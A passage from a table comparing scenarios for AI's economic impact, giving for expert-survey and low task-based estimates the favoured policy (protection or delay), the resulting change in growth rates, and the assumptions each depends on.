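| 4 | Expert surveys | Permanent protection for the 2040s, delay before 2030 | Growth of 2.5% falls to 2.3% | Respondents expected much more growth from AI than their medians suggest, or ignored politics |
| 5 | Low task-based estimates | Delay, though neither matters much | Growth falls by about 0.01 percentage points a year | AI becomes profitable in most exposed tasks, so that law and not cost limits its use |
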